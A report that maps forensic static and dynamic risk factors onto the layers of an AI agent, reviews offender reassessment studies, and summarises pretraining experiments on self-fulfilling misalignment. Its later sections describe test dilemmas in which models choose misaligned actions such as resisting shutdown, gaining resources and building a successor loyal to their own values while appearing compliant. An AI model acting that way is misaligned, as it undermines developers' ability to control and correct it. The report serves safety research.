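# Static and Dynamic Risk Factors in AI Agents: Which Tests to Repeat After Which Change

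## Risk factors in people and the parts of an AI agent

Psychologists, probation officers and parole boards use risk factors to estimate how likely a person is to commit violence or reoffend. Risk factors are features of the person or their circumstances that predict these harms. A static risk factor, such as a past conviction, is one that no intervention can change. A dynamic risk factor, such as drug use, can change by itself or through intervention. The distinction matters most for deciding what to assess again. An assessor can score a criminal record once, but an answer about drug use may be out of date a few months later.

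People who test AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or browsing the web. After an agent has been tested for safety, or for how well it cooperates with other agents, someone changes it by switching to a new model version, rewriting its instructions or adding a tool. The change may come from the developer (the organisation that trains the model) or the operator (the organisation that builds and runs an agent with it). Rerunning every test after every change is expensive, but without any retesting, the results describe only an earlier version of the agent. It would therefore help to know which parts of an agent are static risk factors, like a person's criminal record, and which are dynamic, like drug use.

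### Static, stable and acute

In *Violence Risk Assessment*, a review of research on psychiatric patients and offenders, Douglas and Skeem (2005) trace the interest in changeable risk factors to a change in clinicians' work. Hospital stays had become shorter, clinicians were treating more potentially violent patients in the community, and a single prediction made at discharge did little to help them decide what to do from week to week. Most instruments were suited to making that single prediction. The HCR-20, an already heavily studied checklist, was a partial exception because only ten of its twenty items cover history, while five cover the person's current mental state and five cover future circumstances.

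Douglas and Skeem distinguish risk status from risk state. Risk status is how risky a person is compared with others, and it depends largely on static factors. Risk state is how risky that person is now compared with other times, and it depends heavily on the current levels of dynamic factors. Two people with identical records have about the same risk status. If one of them relapses into drug use in March, that person's risk state has probably risen, but a scale that counts only past offences gives the same score as in February.

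Dynamic factors also differ in how quickly they change. Hanson and Harris (1999), in *The Sex Offender Need Assessment Rating (SONAR)*, a report for the Canadian government, divided them into stable and acute factors. Stable factors, such as alcoholism, last for months or years, while acute factors, such as intoxication, may last for days or only minutes. An acute factor may have no bearing on a person's long-term potential to reoffend, but it helps show when an offence is most likely. Hassan, Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues (2022), in *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, also define stable factors as taking significant work to change.

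The kind of factor to look at depends on the decision. *Dynamic Predictors Of Sexual Recidivism* (Hanson and Harris, 1998) matched static factors to long-term questions, such as whether a court should declare someone a dangerous offender; stable factors to questions about lasting change, such as parole or the outcome of treatment; and acute factors to monitoring under supervision. In *Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision*, Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2007) used these distinctions to schedule assessments. They asked 156 parole and probation officers, who supervised a total of 997 people, to score static factors at intake, stable factors every six months and acute factors at every meeting.

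Such a timetable is meant to make assessments frequent enough to catch a factor's rises and falls. But Douglas and Skeem warned that, as of 2005, there were hardly any systematic data on how fast particular factors change, and they called the stable and acute kinds hypothetical, though useful. Six months was a sensible interval for a stable factor, but no one had derived it from a measured rate of change. Later work such as *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* examines whether repeated scoring improves prediction.

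The word "static" is misleading, because a criminal record can gain new convictions, although nobody can remove the old ones.

### Markers and causes

Knowing that a factor changes does not establish that changing it would help. Kraemer, Kazdin, Offord and colleagues (1997) proposed stricter vocabulary for this, on the grounds that medical researchers were using "risk factor" and "cause" too loosely. They distinguish fixed markers, variable markers and causal risk factors, and they award each label on documented evidence, so that a plausible story about mechanism does not turn a marker into a cause. Douglas and Skeem take from them a test with three steps. A causal dynamic risk factor is a variable that researchers have shown to

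1. precede the harm and raise its likelihood,
2. change, spontaneously or through intervention, and
3. change the likelihood of the harm when someone or something alters it.

Their example is drinking. Suppose patients who drink heavily are more often violent. Alcohol may lead to violence by removing inhibitions, in which case a clinician who gets a patient to drink less makes violence less likely. Or the patient may drink with friends who are repeatedly violent, and their influence may cause the violence. Then the patient could stop drinking, keep the friends, and be as dangerous as before. Drinking predicts violence and passes the first two steps in both cases, so only the third step distinguishes them. In the second case drinking is a risk marker, a feature that predicts harm but has not been shown to cause it.

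Researchers can look for such cases before running an experiment. A follow-up paper, *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (Kraemer, Stice and colleagues, 2001), defines a proxy risk factor by three observable relations. Factor B is a proxy for factor A if the two correlate, B does not come before A, and A alone predicts the outcome better than B alone or any combination of the two. In the drinking example, a clinician who already knew about the friends would learn nothing more about the danger from the drinking. These relations provide only supporting evidence, however, and demonstrating a cause usually takes something like a randomised trial, which is expensive and tends to come late in the research.

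A real cause of violence can also predict it badly if the cause has come and gone before the period in which violence is measured, as Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015) point out in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*. They add that treating a factor that only predicts violence cannot prevent it, however accurate the predictor. Their study followed people whom 32 secure psychiatric units in England and Wales had released into the community. Violent thoughts or intentions in one six-month period only weakly predicted violence in the next (an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination). Within the same six months, the AUC was 0.79.

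Coid and colleagues call the same-period model causal, which overstates the evidence by Kraemer's standard. Within a single window, nobody can tell whether the thoughts came before the violence, so the first step is not established. Neither is the third, because nobody altered anything. The raters also drew on interviews and case notes that covered the violent incidents, which could have inflated the same-period figure. The safer reading is that the condition of a fast-moving factor six months ago is weak evidence about today.

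The third step is often easy to carry out with an AI agent. An experimenter can copy the agent, change one part, hold the rest fixed and run the same test again, which no one can do with a patient. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more than correlation when someone claims that a part of an agent matters for safety. The experimenter first needs to know what the agent's parts are.

### What an agent is made of

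*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes an agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts, and $\Sigma_t$ is everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Every change to the agent therefore turns $\theta_t$ into $\theta_{t+1}$, $\Sigma_t$ into $\Sigma_{t+1}$, or both. The survey describes changes to the weights as slower and longer-lasting, and changes around the model as typically faster and easier to reverse.

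A model starts with an architecture, the design of the network, which fixes how many layers there are and how they connect. Pretraining then adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further to follow instructions and behave safely, for instance by refusing certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune them, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service without handing the weights over.

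Training after pretraining can require little time and hardware. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, and measures how far the agent can raise the base model's score. This is only weak evidence of what a leading developer needs to post-train its main product, because one of the base models, Gemma-3-4B, is small and the aim was a better score on one test. It does show that an AI agent can complete a meaningful training run within ten hours without a human operating it.

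The remaining parts are text and ordinary software. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a file editor or a search engine. The scaffold, or harness, is the program that connects these parts. It passes the current context to the model, reads the model's output, carries out any tool call, adds the result to the context and repeats the process. It may also handle permissions and compress the context when it grows too long. Memory is stored text from earlier sessions that the scaffold retrieves and shows to the model again.

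Terms for the parts of an agent vary between papers. Ren and colleagues count prompts and memory as parts of the scaffold, and *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that updates both harness and weights, uses the word for every part of the agent except the model. This report separates prompt, tools, scaffold and memory because different people change them at different speeds. The speeds and costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements.

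| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Developer | Months, since a new design normally needs new pretraining | As for pretraining |
| Pretraining | Developer | Weeks to months | Very high for a leading model |
| Base model | Developer, by training a successor | Months | As for pretraining |
| Post-training | Developer | Days to months | High for a leading model, low for a small one |
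| Fine-tuning | Developer, or anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service | Hours to days | Low to moderate |
| System prompt | Operator | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Tools | Operator, or whoever supplies the tool | Minutes to days | Some engineering time |
| Scaffold | Operator, or whoever supplies the scaffold | Hours to weeks | Engineering time and debugging |
| Memory | The agent in use, its users, the operator | Every session | Almost nothing |

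The party in the second column can be another AI agent. *ReCreate* (2026) describes an agent that improves other agents by reading records of their successes and failures and then editing their prompts, workflows, tools and memory. The items in the lower rows of the table can then change many times before a person looks at any of them.

A configuration is a particular combination of model version, system prompt, tools, scaffold and memory. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the configuration that produced it, but much testing is done on a different configuration from the one deployed. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object that standard methods ask a bare model what it would do in hypothetical scenarios, and that its answers may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with tools in a real deployment.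 Only four of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

### A first mapping

The parts of an AI agent seem to match the types of risk factor in people. Architecture, pretraining and the base model would be static factors, since they are the agent's history. Post-training and fine-tuning would be stable dynamic factors, which take time and effort to change. The system prompt, tools and scaffold would be acute factors, which can change from one day to the next. Memory fits badly because it can change in every session, like an acute factor, but also accumulates like a criminal record, except that it can be deleted.

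No published work appears to apply the forensic categories to AI agents. The mapping here is this report's own analogy and is a hypothesis. The most similar published scheme is in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), which divides a long-running agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training, self-narrative (persistent descriptions of the agent's role and character, which overlap with the system prompt), memory, and changes to the weights during use. Tallam compares pretraining to an inherited biological endowment. This differs slightly from a criminal history and is closer to what Kraemer and colleagues would call a fixed marker.

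Tallam's scheme also brings out something that a sorting by speed leaves out. Each layer gets four scores between 0 and 1: how fast it changes ($\mu$), how strongly it affects what comes after it ($c$), how reversible it is ($r$) and how observable it is ($o$). The burden of governing the layer is then

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}.$$

Self-narrative changes fastest, with $\mu = 1$, but has the lowest burden, 0.02, because anyone can read the text and restore the old version. The burden is 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weight changes during use. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations and did not measure them, so the ranking is only as good as those choices. But the structure of the formula seems right. Two layers that change equally fast can need very different amounts of retesting if only one is easy to inspect and restore.

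A single score also doesn't fully capture reversibility. In a small experiment, Tallam changed an agent's self-description from cautious to decisive, let the agent accumulate memories under the new description, then restored the old description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace tasks for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 at the outset, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used a single model family, and the memories recorded users who wanted speed and confidence. Those memories were something like a second set of instructions, so their effect is not surprising. However, the formula gives self-narrative a reversibility of 0.95, which in an agent with memory describes how easily the text can be restored, but apparently not the behaviour.

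A deeper difficulty is that "fixed" means something different in the two fields. Nobody can undo a past offence, whether offender, clinician or court, but an agent's weights are fixed only for some of the parties. An operator who reaches a model through the developer's service cannot alter its weights, while the developer can and expects to replace them. This is the usual situation, since nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so an operator outside those three developers usually builds on weights it does not own. Such an operator also cannot be sure of noticing a replacement, because the model behind a fixed name can change without being announced, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AGENT-RISK*.

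The label "static" should therefore specify for whom. A factor may be static for the operator, for example, between one model version and the next. When the developer replaces the base model, the closest forensic comparison is arguably a new person on the caseload. The old file describes somebody else, so risk status has to be assessed before risk state.

The mapping is correct about speed almost by construction, since prompts change faster than base models. It also assumes that influence on behaviour follows the same order, with slow layers setting a baseline and fast layers moving the agent around it, and this could be false. If pretraining works like history, its effects should survive later training. If fine-tuning works like a stable factor, a short run on narrow data should not change behaviour broadly. If the prompt is only an acute factor, two different models under the same prompt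 should differ more, over many tests, than one model under two prompts. Each prediction can be checked with the third step of the causal test, which is to change one layer, keep the others fixed, and measure whether the rate of harm changes.

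## Reassessing people under supervision: what repeated testing added

Retesting makes sense only if a new result is a better guide than an old one. Researchers have checked this for people on probation and parole, whose officers repeatedly score them on the same scales, and the findings conflict. One Canadian study of men supervised after sexual offences found that newer scores predicted reoffending better than older ones. Another, of teenagers on probation, found no detectable benefit from reassessment.

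### Two scales and a measure of accuracy

The study of men, *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* (a 2023 report by Lee and colleagues for Public Safety Canada), covers two scales. ACUTE-2007 measures fast-changing factors with seven items, such as access to victims and substance abuse. Total scores range from 0 to 21, and the assessment adds five to ten minutes to a routine meeting. STABLE-2007 measures slower-changing factors with 13 items, such as impulsivity and cooperation with supervision, and has a maximum score of 26. It usually takes an interview of 90 to 120 minutes and a review of the person's file.

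Lee and colleagues analysed two samples. The first was 795 men from Hanson and colleagues' supervision project, which produced both scales. The second was 4,221 men supervised by British Columbia's correctional service between 2005 and 2013. Probation officers scored these men as part of their ordinary work. The second sample is probably the better guide to everyday practice, since it is larger and the developers did not build the scales on it.

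The measure of accuracy is Harrell's C, the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher score reoffends first. It uses the same scale as the AUC, where .5 is chance. The field usually treats .56 as a small effect, .64 as a moderate one and .71 as a large one.

Suppose an officer supervises four men. Adam scores 9 and reoffends on day 20. Ben scores 4 and reoffends on day 60. Carl scores 6, Dan scores 2, and neither reoffends. The men form six pairs, but Carl and Dan's pair is uninformative because neither reoffended. In four of the other five pairs, the man with the higher score reoffended first. The exception is Ben and Carl, so C is 4/5, or .8. Now suppose the officer scores Ben again on day 40 and gets a 7. Ben's latest score is above Carl's by the time Ben reoffends, so C rises to 1. Reassessment can raise C only by reordering people in this way, so C would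 stay the same if everyone's score rose by two points.

### How accuracy fell as scores aged

Lee and colleagues tested how quickly scores go out of date by holding each score fixed for a window of 30 to 180 days, ignoring any newer score until the window ended. They counted only reoffences within that window. For any reoffending, which includes breaches of supervision conditions, the C of ACUTE-2007 fell from .73 at 30 days to .66 at 180 days in the first sample, and from .708 to .680 in the second.

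The "stable" scale also lost accuracy, with its C falling from .824 to .691 in the first sample and from .746 to .692 in the second. These drops were larger than the acute scale's, although Lee and colleagues had expected a slower decline. The highest values are also the least precise. In the first sample, STABLE-2007 reached .903 for violent reoffending at 30 days, but only nine of 794 men had reoffended, and the 95% confidence interval runs from .633 to .999.

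Ageing scores are only one possible reason for these falls. A longer window also takes in more reoffences (131 instead of 61 for the acute scale in the first sample), and the extra ones may be harder to predict from any score. It is safer to keep the reoffences the same and vary only how fresh the scores are. The tables in the report allow this comparison for any reoffending:

| Sample and scale | Window | First score ever | One score per window | Latest score |
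|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, ACUTE-2007 | 30 days | .703 | .732 | .723 |
| First sample, ACUTE-2007 | 180 days | .635 | .658 | .667 |
| Second sample, ACUTE-2007 | 30 days | .689 | .708 | .711 |
| Second sample, ACUTE-2007 | 180 days | .678 | .680 | .708 |
| Second sample, STABLE-2007 | 30 days | .745 | .746 | .746 |
| Second sample, STABLE-2007 | 180 days | .693 | .692 | .696 |

In the first sample, the accuracy of the first recorded score drops from .703 to .635 between the two windows, even though nobody updated the score. That is nearly as large as the drop Lee and colleagues report for the acute scale. In the second sample, replacing a score up to six months old with the latest one raises the acute scale's accuracy from .680 to .708, so about three more pairs in every hundred are ranked correctly. The same replacement raises the stable scale's accuracy by only .004. Most of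 the stable scale's apparent decay therefore seems to come from which reoffences each window includes. This is not certain, because some men had only one assessment, so their first score was also their latest.

Small gains can still be real. Lee and colleagues also compared how well each version fitted the data, using the Bayesian information criterion, on which a difference above 10 counts as very strong evidence. In the second sample, the latest scores fitted better than the first scores by 110 on the acute scale and by 17.6 on the stable scale.

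The clearest result in the table, though, is that the first assessment already gave the officers a lot of information. Its values never fall below .635, and Lee and colleagues found no point within the periods they studied at which it stopped being predictive.

Another limit of Harrell's C is that it measures only whether a scale puts people in the right order. Morrison, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Field Validity of Static-99R and STABLE-2007*, extended the follow-up of the British Columbia men to an average of 15 years. The norms that combine STABLE-2007 with a scale of static factors predicted that 10.8% would commit another sexual offence within five years, but 6.6% did. A scale can therefore rank people moderately well while overstating their risk by more than half.

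### Three reasons why reassessment might help

Viljoen, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?*, separately tested the different ways a second assessment could improve on a first. Their research assistants assessed 156 people aged 12 to 18 on probation around Vancouver every three months for a year, making 624 assessments in all. They used two common scales for adolescents, the SAVRY for violence and the YLS/CMI for reoffending in general, and then checked criminal charges over two years.

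The first SAVRY score predicted new charges about equally well over short and long periods, with AUCs of .71, .71, .70 and .72 for any new charge within 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Because those periods overlap, early offences could have raised the later AUCs, but a separate calculation rules this out. The AUC was .73 for the first three months and .75 for the second year alone. These results do not fit the shelf-life hypothesis, which holds that a score expires and so should predict offences next month better than offences next year.

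Under the dynamic change hypothesis, a teenager should offend more when their score rises above their own average. Charges were too rare to test this, so Viljoen and colleagues used the teenagers' own reports. Teenagers with higher average SAVRY scores reported more offending, and in the fitted model each extra point on that average went with roughly 14% more self-reported violence. There was no detectable increase when a teenager's score rose above their own average.

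The familiarity hypothesis is that an assessor learns more about a person at each meeting and so might score that person more accurately the second time, even if the person hasn't changed. Predictions did not improve with the number of earlier assessments, or when the same assistant had carried them out.

None of the three hypotheses was supported, but 156 people are too few to rule out a small benefit. The average of a teenager's scores had a higher AUC than the first score in all four comparisons (for any charge on the SAVRY, .79 against .73), but Viljoen and colleagues counted these differences as non-significant because the confidence intervals overlapped. The gain in the British Columbia data was about half that size, and a study in which a difference of .06 was not significant could hardly have detected one of .03. An average can also predict better than a single score simply because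 averaging cancels out random scoring errors.

### The same scale in Iowa, New Zealand and Oklahoma

Several correctional services use the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR), which makes it easier to compare results between places. Its 19 items are divided into three parts, called Stable, Acute and Protect. Protect covers strengths such as supportive relationships. In *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry*, Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin (2024) examined 33,965 assessments of 4,736 adults under supervision in Iowa and found that scores changed little. In a larger group of about 11,400 people, the first total score predicted a return to custody for breaking supervision conditions with an AUC of .67. The latest score had an AUC of .69, but the improvement was not significant. The latest scores did not predict new crimes,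 though that analysis included only 28 reoffenders.

Part of the explanation is that Iowa's software filled in the form automatically, apparently from the previous assessment. Quality reviews also found that a fair number of staff had not completed reassessments as policy required. An unknown share of the 33,965 assessments may therefore repeat earlier answers under a new date.

New Zealand's results were more favourable. In *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism*, Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues (2020) followed 3,421 people on parole whose officers rescored the DRAOR about once a week. According to Rieger and colleagues' summary, recent scores predicted reoffending over the next week or two better than either first scores or averages of earlier scores. If reassessment helped only by cancelling out random errors, the averages should have predicted better than the recent scores.

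A finding that change predicts reoffending is easy to over-read, as Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek (2023), in *Does Risk Change Simply Indicate Current Risk for Recidivism or Something More?*, point out. Let $B$ be the first score and $R$ the reassessment. A model that uses the first score and the change is

$$\beta_1 B + \beta_2 (R - B) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,B + \beta_2 R.$$

The weight on the change, $\beta_2$, equals the weight on the new score. A significant $\beta_2$ may therefore show only that a recent assessment is more accurate. To find out whether the change itself matters, researchers have to compare people with the same current score. For example, a parolee whose score has risen from 3 to 6 might be more dangerous than one whose score has stayed at 6.

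Davies and colleagues ran this comparison on high-risk male parolees in *Do Some Dynamic Risk Factors Signal Imminent Recidivism?* (2023). Recent change on the Acute part predicted imminent reoffending even after they controlled for the current Acute score. It was also more strongly associated with imminent reoffending than change on the Stable part was. Large swings in a man's Acute scores also improved prediction, but swings in his Stable scores did not. This is some of the best evidence for the distinction between stable and acute factors, which rested mainly on theory when Douglas and Skeem wrote.

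Lloyd, Stone and Coulter found similar results in a smaller American study, *Enhancing Criminogenic Needs Assessment with Regular Reassessments of Acute Dynamic Risk*. Federal probation officers in Oklahoma scored the DRAOR about monthly for 244 high-risk people. For violent reoffending, only new Acute scores predicted better than the first ones. Criminal history alone had a C of .55 for violence, and adding the latest Acute score raised it to .67, but there were only 21 violent reoffences. The gains were larger for reoffending of any kind, but 79 of those 126 events were revocations, where a court or agency ends someone's supervision because they broke its conditions. An officer who has just recorded a bad month may also be the one who reports the breach, so the score and the outcome are not fully independent.

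### Why the results differ

It helps to write the score of person $i$ at time $t$ as

$$X_{it} = \mu_i + d_{it} + e_{it},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the person's usual level, $d_{it}$ is a real departure from it and $e_{it}$ is scoring error. A single assessment is enough to estimate $\mu_i$ roughly, and more assessments improve the estimate by averaging out $e_{it}$. Only $d_{it}$ can make this month's score more informative than last month's for a reason other than luck.

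In several of these groups, $d_{it}$ was small. *Dynamic relationship between multiple START assessments and violent incidents over time* (Whittington, Bjørngaard and colleagues, 2014) covers 475 assessments of 50 patients in a secure psychiatric unit, made with a scale designed to measure short-term change. Lasting differences between patients accounted for more than 80% of the variation in scores. In Iowa the figure was 84% for the Stable part of the DRAOR and 60% for the Acute part. The remaining variation includes both real change and scoring error. The teenagers in Vancouver were receiving ordinary probation services, which may have changed few of them much within three months.

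The scales can also miss real change. DRAOR items have three possible ratings, so a drinking problem can ease considerably without its rating moving from "problematic" to "slightly problematic". Viljoen and colleagues suspect that many SAVRY and YLS/CMI items, though changeable in principle, behave like stable factors. Scores might also drift because officers come to use a scale differently, even if risk has not changed. This now looks unlikely for the two Canadian scales. In a symposium presentation, Lee, Hanson and Babchishin (2026) showed that the items of each scale measured the same underlying traits in the same way from one assessment to the next.

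The timing of assessments matters as much as their content. The New Zealand researchers assessed people frequently and looked one or two weeks ahead for reoffending. Viljoen and colleagues assessed people every three months and looked between three months and two years ahead. A crisis that begins and ends within a fortnight would usually fall between two of their assessments, so any reoffence it caused would look unrelated to changes in score.

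Seen this way, the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Frequent rescoring of fast-changing factors improves short-term prediction, usually by a modest amount. The case for rescoring slow factors on a fixed timetable is much weaker. The Vancouver study's results roughly fit both statements, since it used mostly slow items at long intervals.

### When another assessment is worth its cost

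Lee and colleagues recommend rescoring ACUTE-2007 at every meeting, or at least every 30 days, and STABLE-2007 every six months or after a major change such as finishing treatment. By their figures for scoring time, monthly use of ACUTE-2007 takes one to two hours per person per year, and two STABLE-2007 interviews take three to four hours. In the 180-day comparison for British Columbia, rescoring ACUTE-2007 raised C by about .03 over the first score, while rescoring STABLE-2007 raised it by about .003. The six-month interval is hard to defend on prediction alone. Rescoring after a major change may be the better part of the recommendation, although none of these studies tested it directly.

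A timetable can also require more work than staff are willing to do. Whittington and colleagues studied a psychiatric unit that planned to assess every patient every two weeks. Over 27 months that would have come to about 3,564 assessments, but the researchers obtained only 475 usable ones.

Before repeating an assessment, then, an assessor should want evidence that the score changes by more than it would if the same assessor scored an unchanged person twice. This is hard to establish because people never stay quite the same, whereas a tester can rerun a test on an unchanged AI agent. The new score should also predict harm better than the old one does on the same events, within the period the decision covers. The improvement must also be large enough to change a decision. If a parolee would get weekly meetings at either score, three more correct pairs in a hundred would not change how that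 parolee is supervised.

Predictive accuracy can also understate the value of reassessment. When an officer sees a rising score, steps in and prevents an offence, the data show a high score with no reoffence, which lowers C. Lloyd, Stone and Coulter had no record of how officers responded to the scores, which they name as a limitation of their study. Finding out whether reassessment prevents offences would take a trial that assigns some officers to reassess and others to rely on the first score, then counts the offences in each group.

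## Pretraining data: how far a model's early training stays with it

If pretraining is a static risk factor, like a criminal history, its effects should survive later training. Testing this requires several models that differ only in their pretraining data and go through the same post-training. This is expensive because it requires training each model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with models small enough to cost about $35,000 each.

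Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. A lot of writing on the internet, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety, describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to predict such text may behave the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. By their definition, a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, goes against what an AI's developers and users intend.

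### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

All four models have the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, or individual weights. Their base training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text. The second, called midtraining, used 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, including some multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the format. The models differed in what they read about AI:

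- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list flagged documents about AI or hostile machines, about 9% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced them with other documents from the same collection.
- The third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and takes the misaligned action.
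- The fourth read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which the AI takes the aligned action.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or loyal to the model's current values while only appearing to follow the specification. The misaligned option always brings something useful for many different goals, such as resources or continued operation. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight versions, using four wordings with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

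The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in each direction. A model could do well on these questions because it had read something close to the answer, so the researchers held out another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, and generated no documents for them.

Before any post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the covered questions. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with added documents about misaligned AI, and 9% for the model with added documents about aligned AI. On the held-out questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. Adding documents about aligned AI therefore greatly lowered the rate on both sets of questions, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it slightly, and only on the covered questions.

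The 45% is hard to interpret. A model that answers at random scores 50% on a two-choice test, and so does a model that always picks the first option, because both orders of the options count equally. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of its misaligned choices may come from confusion about the format rather than from anything it learned about how AIs behave. Such confusion cannot explain the 9%, because it pushes scores towards 50%.

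The 9% result may also depend on how closely the added documents matched the test. Most were short, article-like pieces about the same sort of dilemma. When Tice and colleagues instead added long fiction with kind AI characters, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, it helped much less. The test also involved choosing between two written options, which is quite different from acting as an agent.

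### What post-training left in place

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and more than a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. When the system prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with added aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. A difference in about 1% of the pretraining text still led to a gap of 25 percentage points after post-training.

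This is the best evidence here that pretraining acts as a static risk factor, but the post-training was not a severe test of that. Its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, and little in it directly countered the tendencies toward deception and power-seeking that the researchers measured. Two public models of about the same size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, scored 8% and 13% under the same prompt after different training. Better post-training might have closed much of the gap.

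Tice and colleagues also trained models in which the synthetic documents appeared only late in training. In one set, the documents appeared only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training. In another, the researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the covered questions, and its last column gives the rate with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

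| Added documents | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | – | 45% | 34% |
| None (filtered) | – | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI | Extra billion tokens | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned AI | Extra billion tokens | 1% | 9% |

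The model in the third row, which was trained on text about misaligned AI throughout its training, was the worst of the original four before post-training and the second best afterwards. Anyone who chose a model to deploy by testing and ranking the base models would have rejected it in favour of two that ended up worse. In forensic terms, post-training changed the models' risk status (their standing relative to one another), which static factors are supposed to determine.

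Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has read a lot about bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to target. Earlier research on toxic text also suggests this. But the models that saw these documents only late in training ended at 42% and 43%, worse than if they had never seen them. Nobody seems to have a good explanation yet for why early exposure would help and late exposure would hurt. The results could also be due to chance, since the researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, and their error bars cover variation between prompts, not between runs.

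The timing results are also evidence against treating pretraining as a single fixed layer. Adding the aligned documents only in midtraining produced between half and four-fifths of the post-training benefit of adding them throughout, depending on the system prompt. Training on the extra billion tokens, about 0.2% of base training, produced nearly all of that benefit. By proportion, this extra training would cost around $60 at the researchers' prices, plus perhaps $250 to generate the documents. A developer can do it to an existing base model in far less time than it takes to pretrain a new one. The last part of base training is therefore closer to a stable dynamic factor than to a static factor such as a past conviction.

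### Whether the effect wears off

Some earlier work had suggested that further training makes models drift back towards the tendencies they acquired in pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left them. The model trained on the aligned documents kept its advantage, and the model trained on the misaligned documents did not return to its earlier rate.

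Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a different result. They trained the openly available model Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers with a similar message. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the copy trained on documents scored 48% and the other 42%. After 5,000, both scored 52%.

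Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the disagreement, since they trained a model on their documents after it had been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Order can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model, and ordinary instruction training still lowered its compassion scores a great deal. The amount of text is at least as plausible an explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million tokens of documents, roughly a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used even in their late-stage models.

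A small amount of harmful training can also undo a tendency that survives harmless training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection.

### Missing knowledge and the price of restoring it

Pretraining data also determines what a model knows. A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons can remove the relevant documents before training. The resulting gap in knowledge might be more permanent than a tendency, because fine-tuning would have to supply the missing information to fill it, whereas it can shift a tendency by making one familiar behaviour more likely than another.

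*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which Tice and colleagues later used as the starting point for their unfiltered model. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. But they scored near chance on questions about weapons-relevant biology when the format did not let them compare the listed answers.

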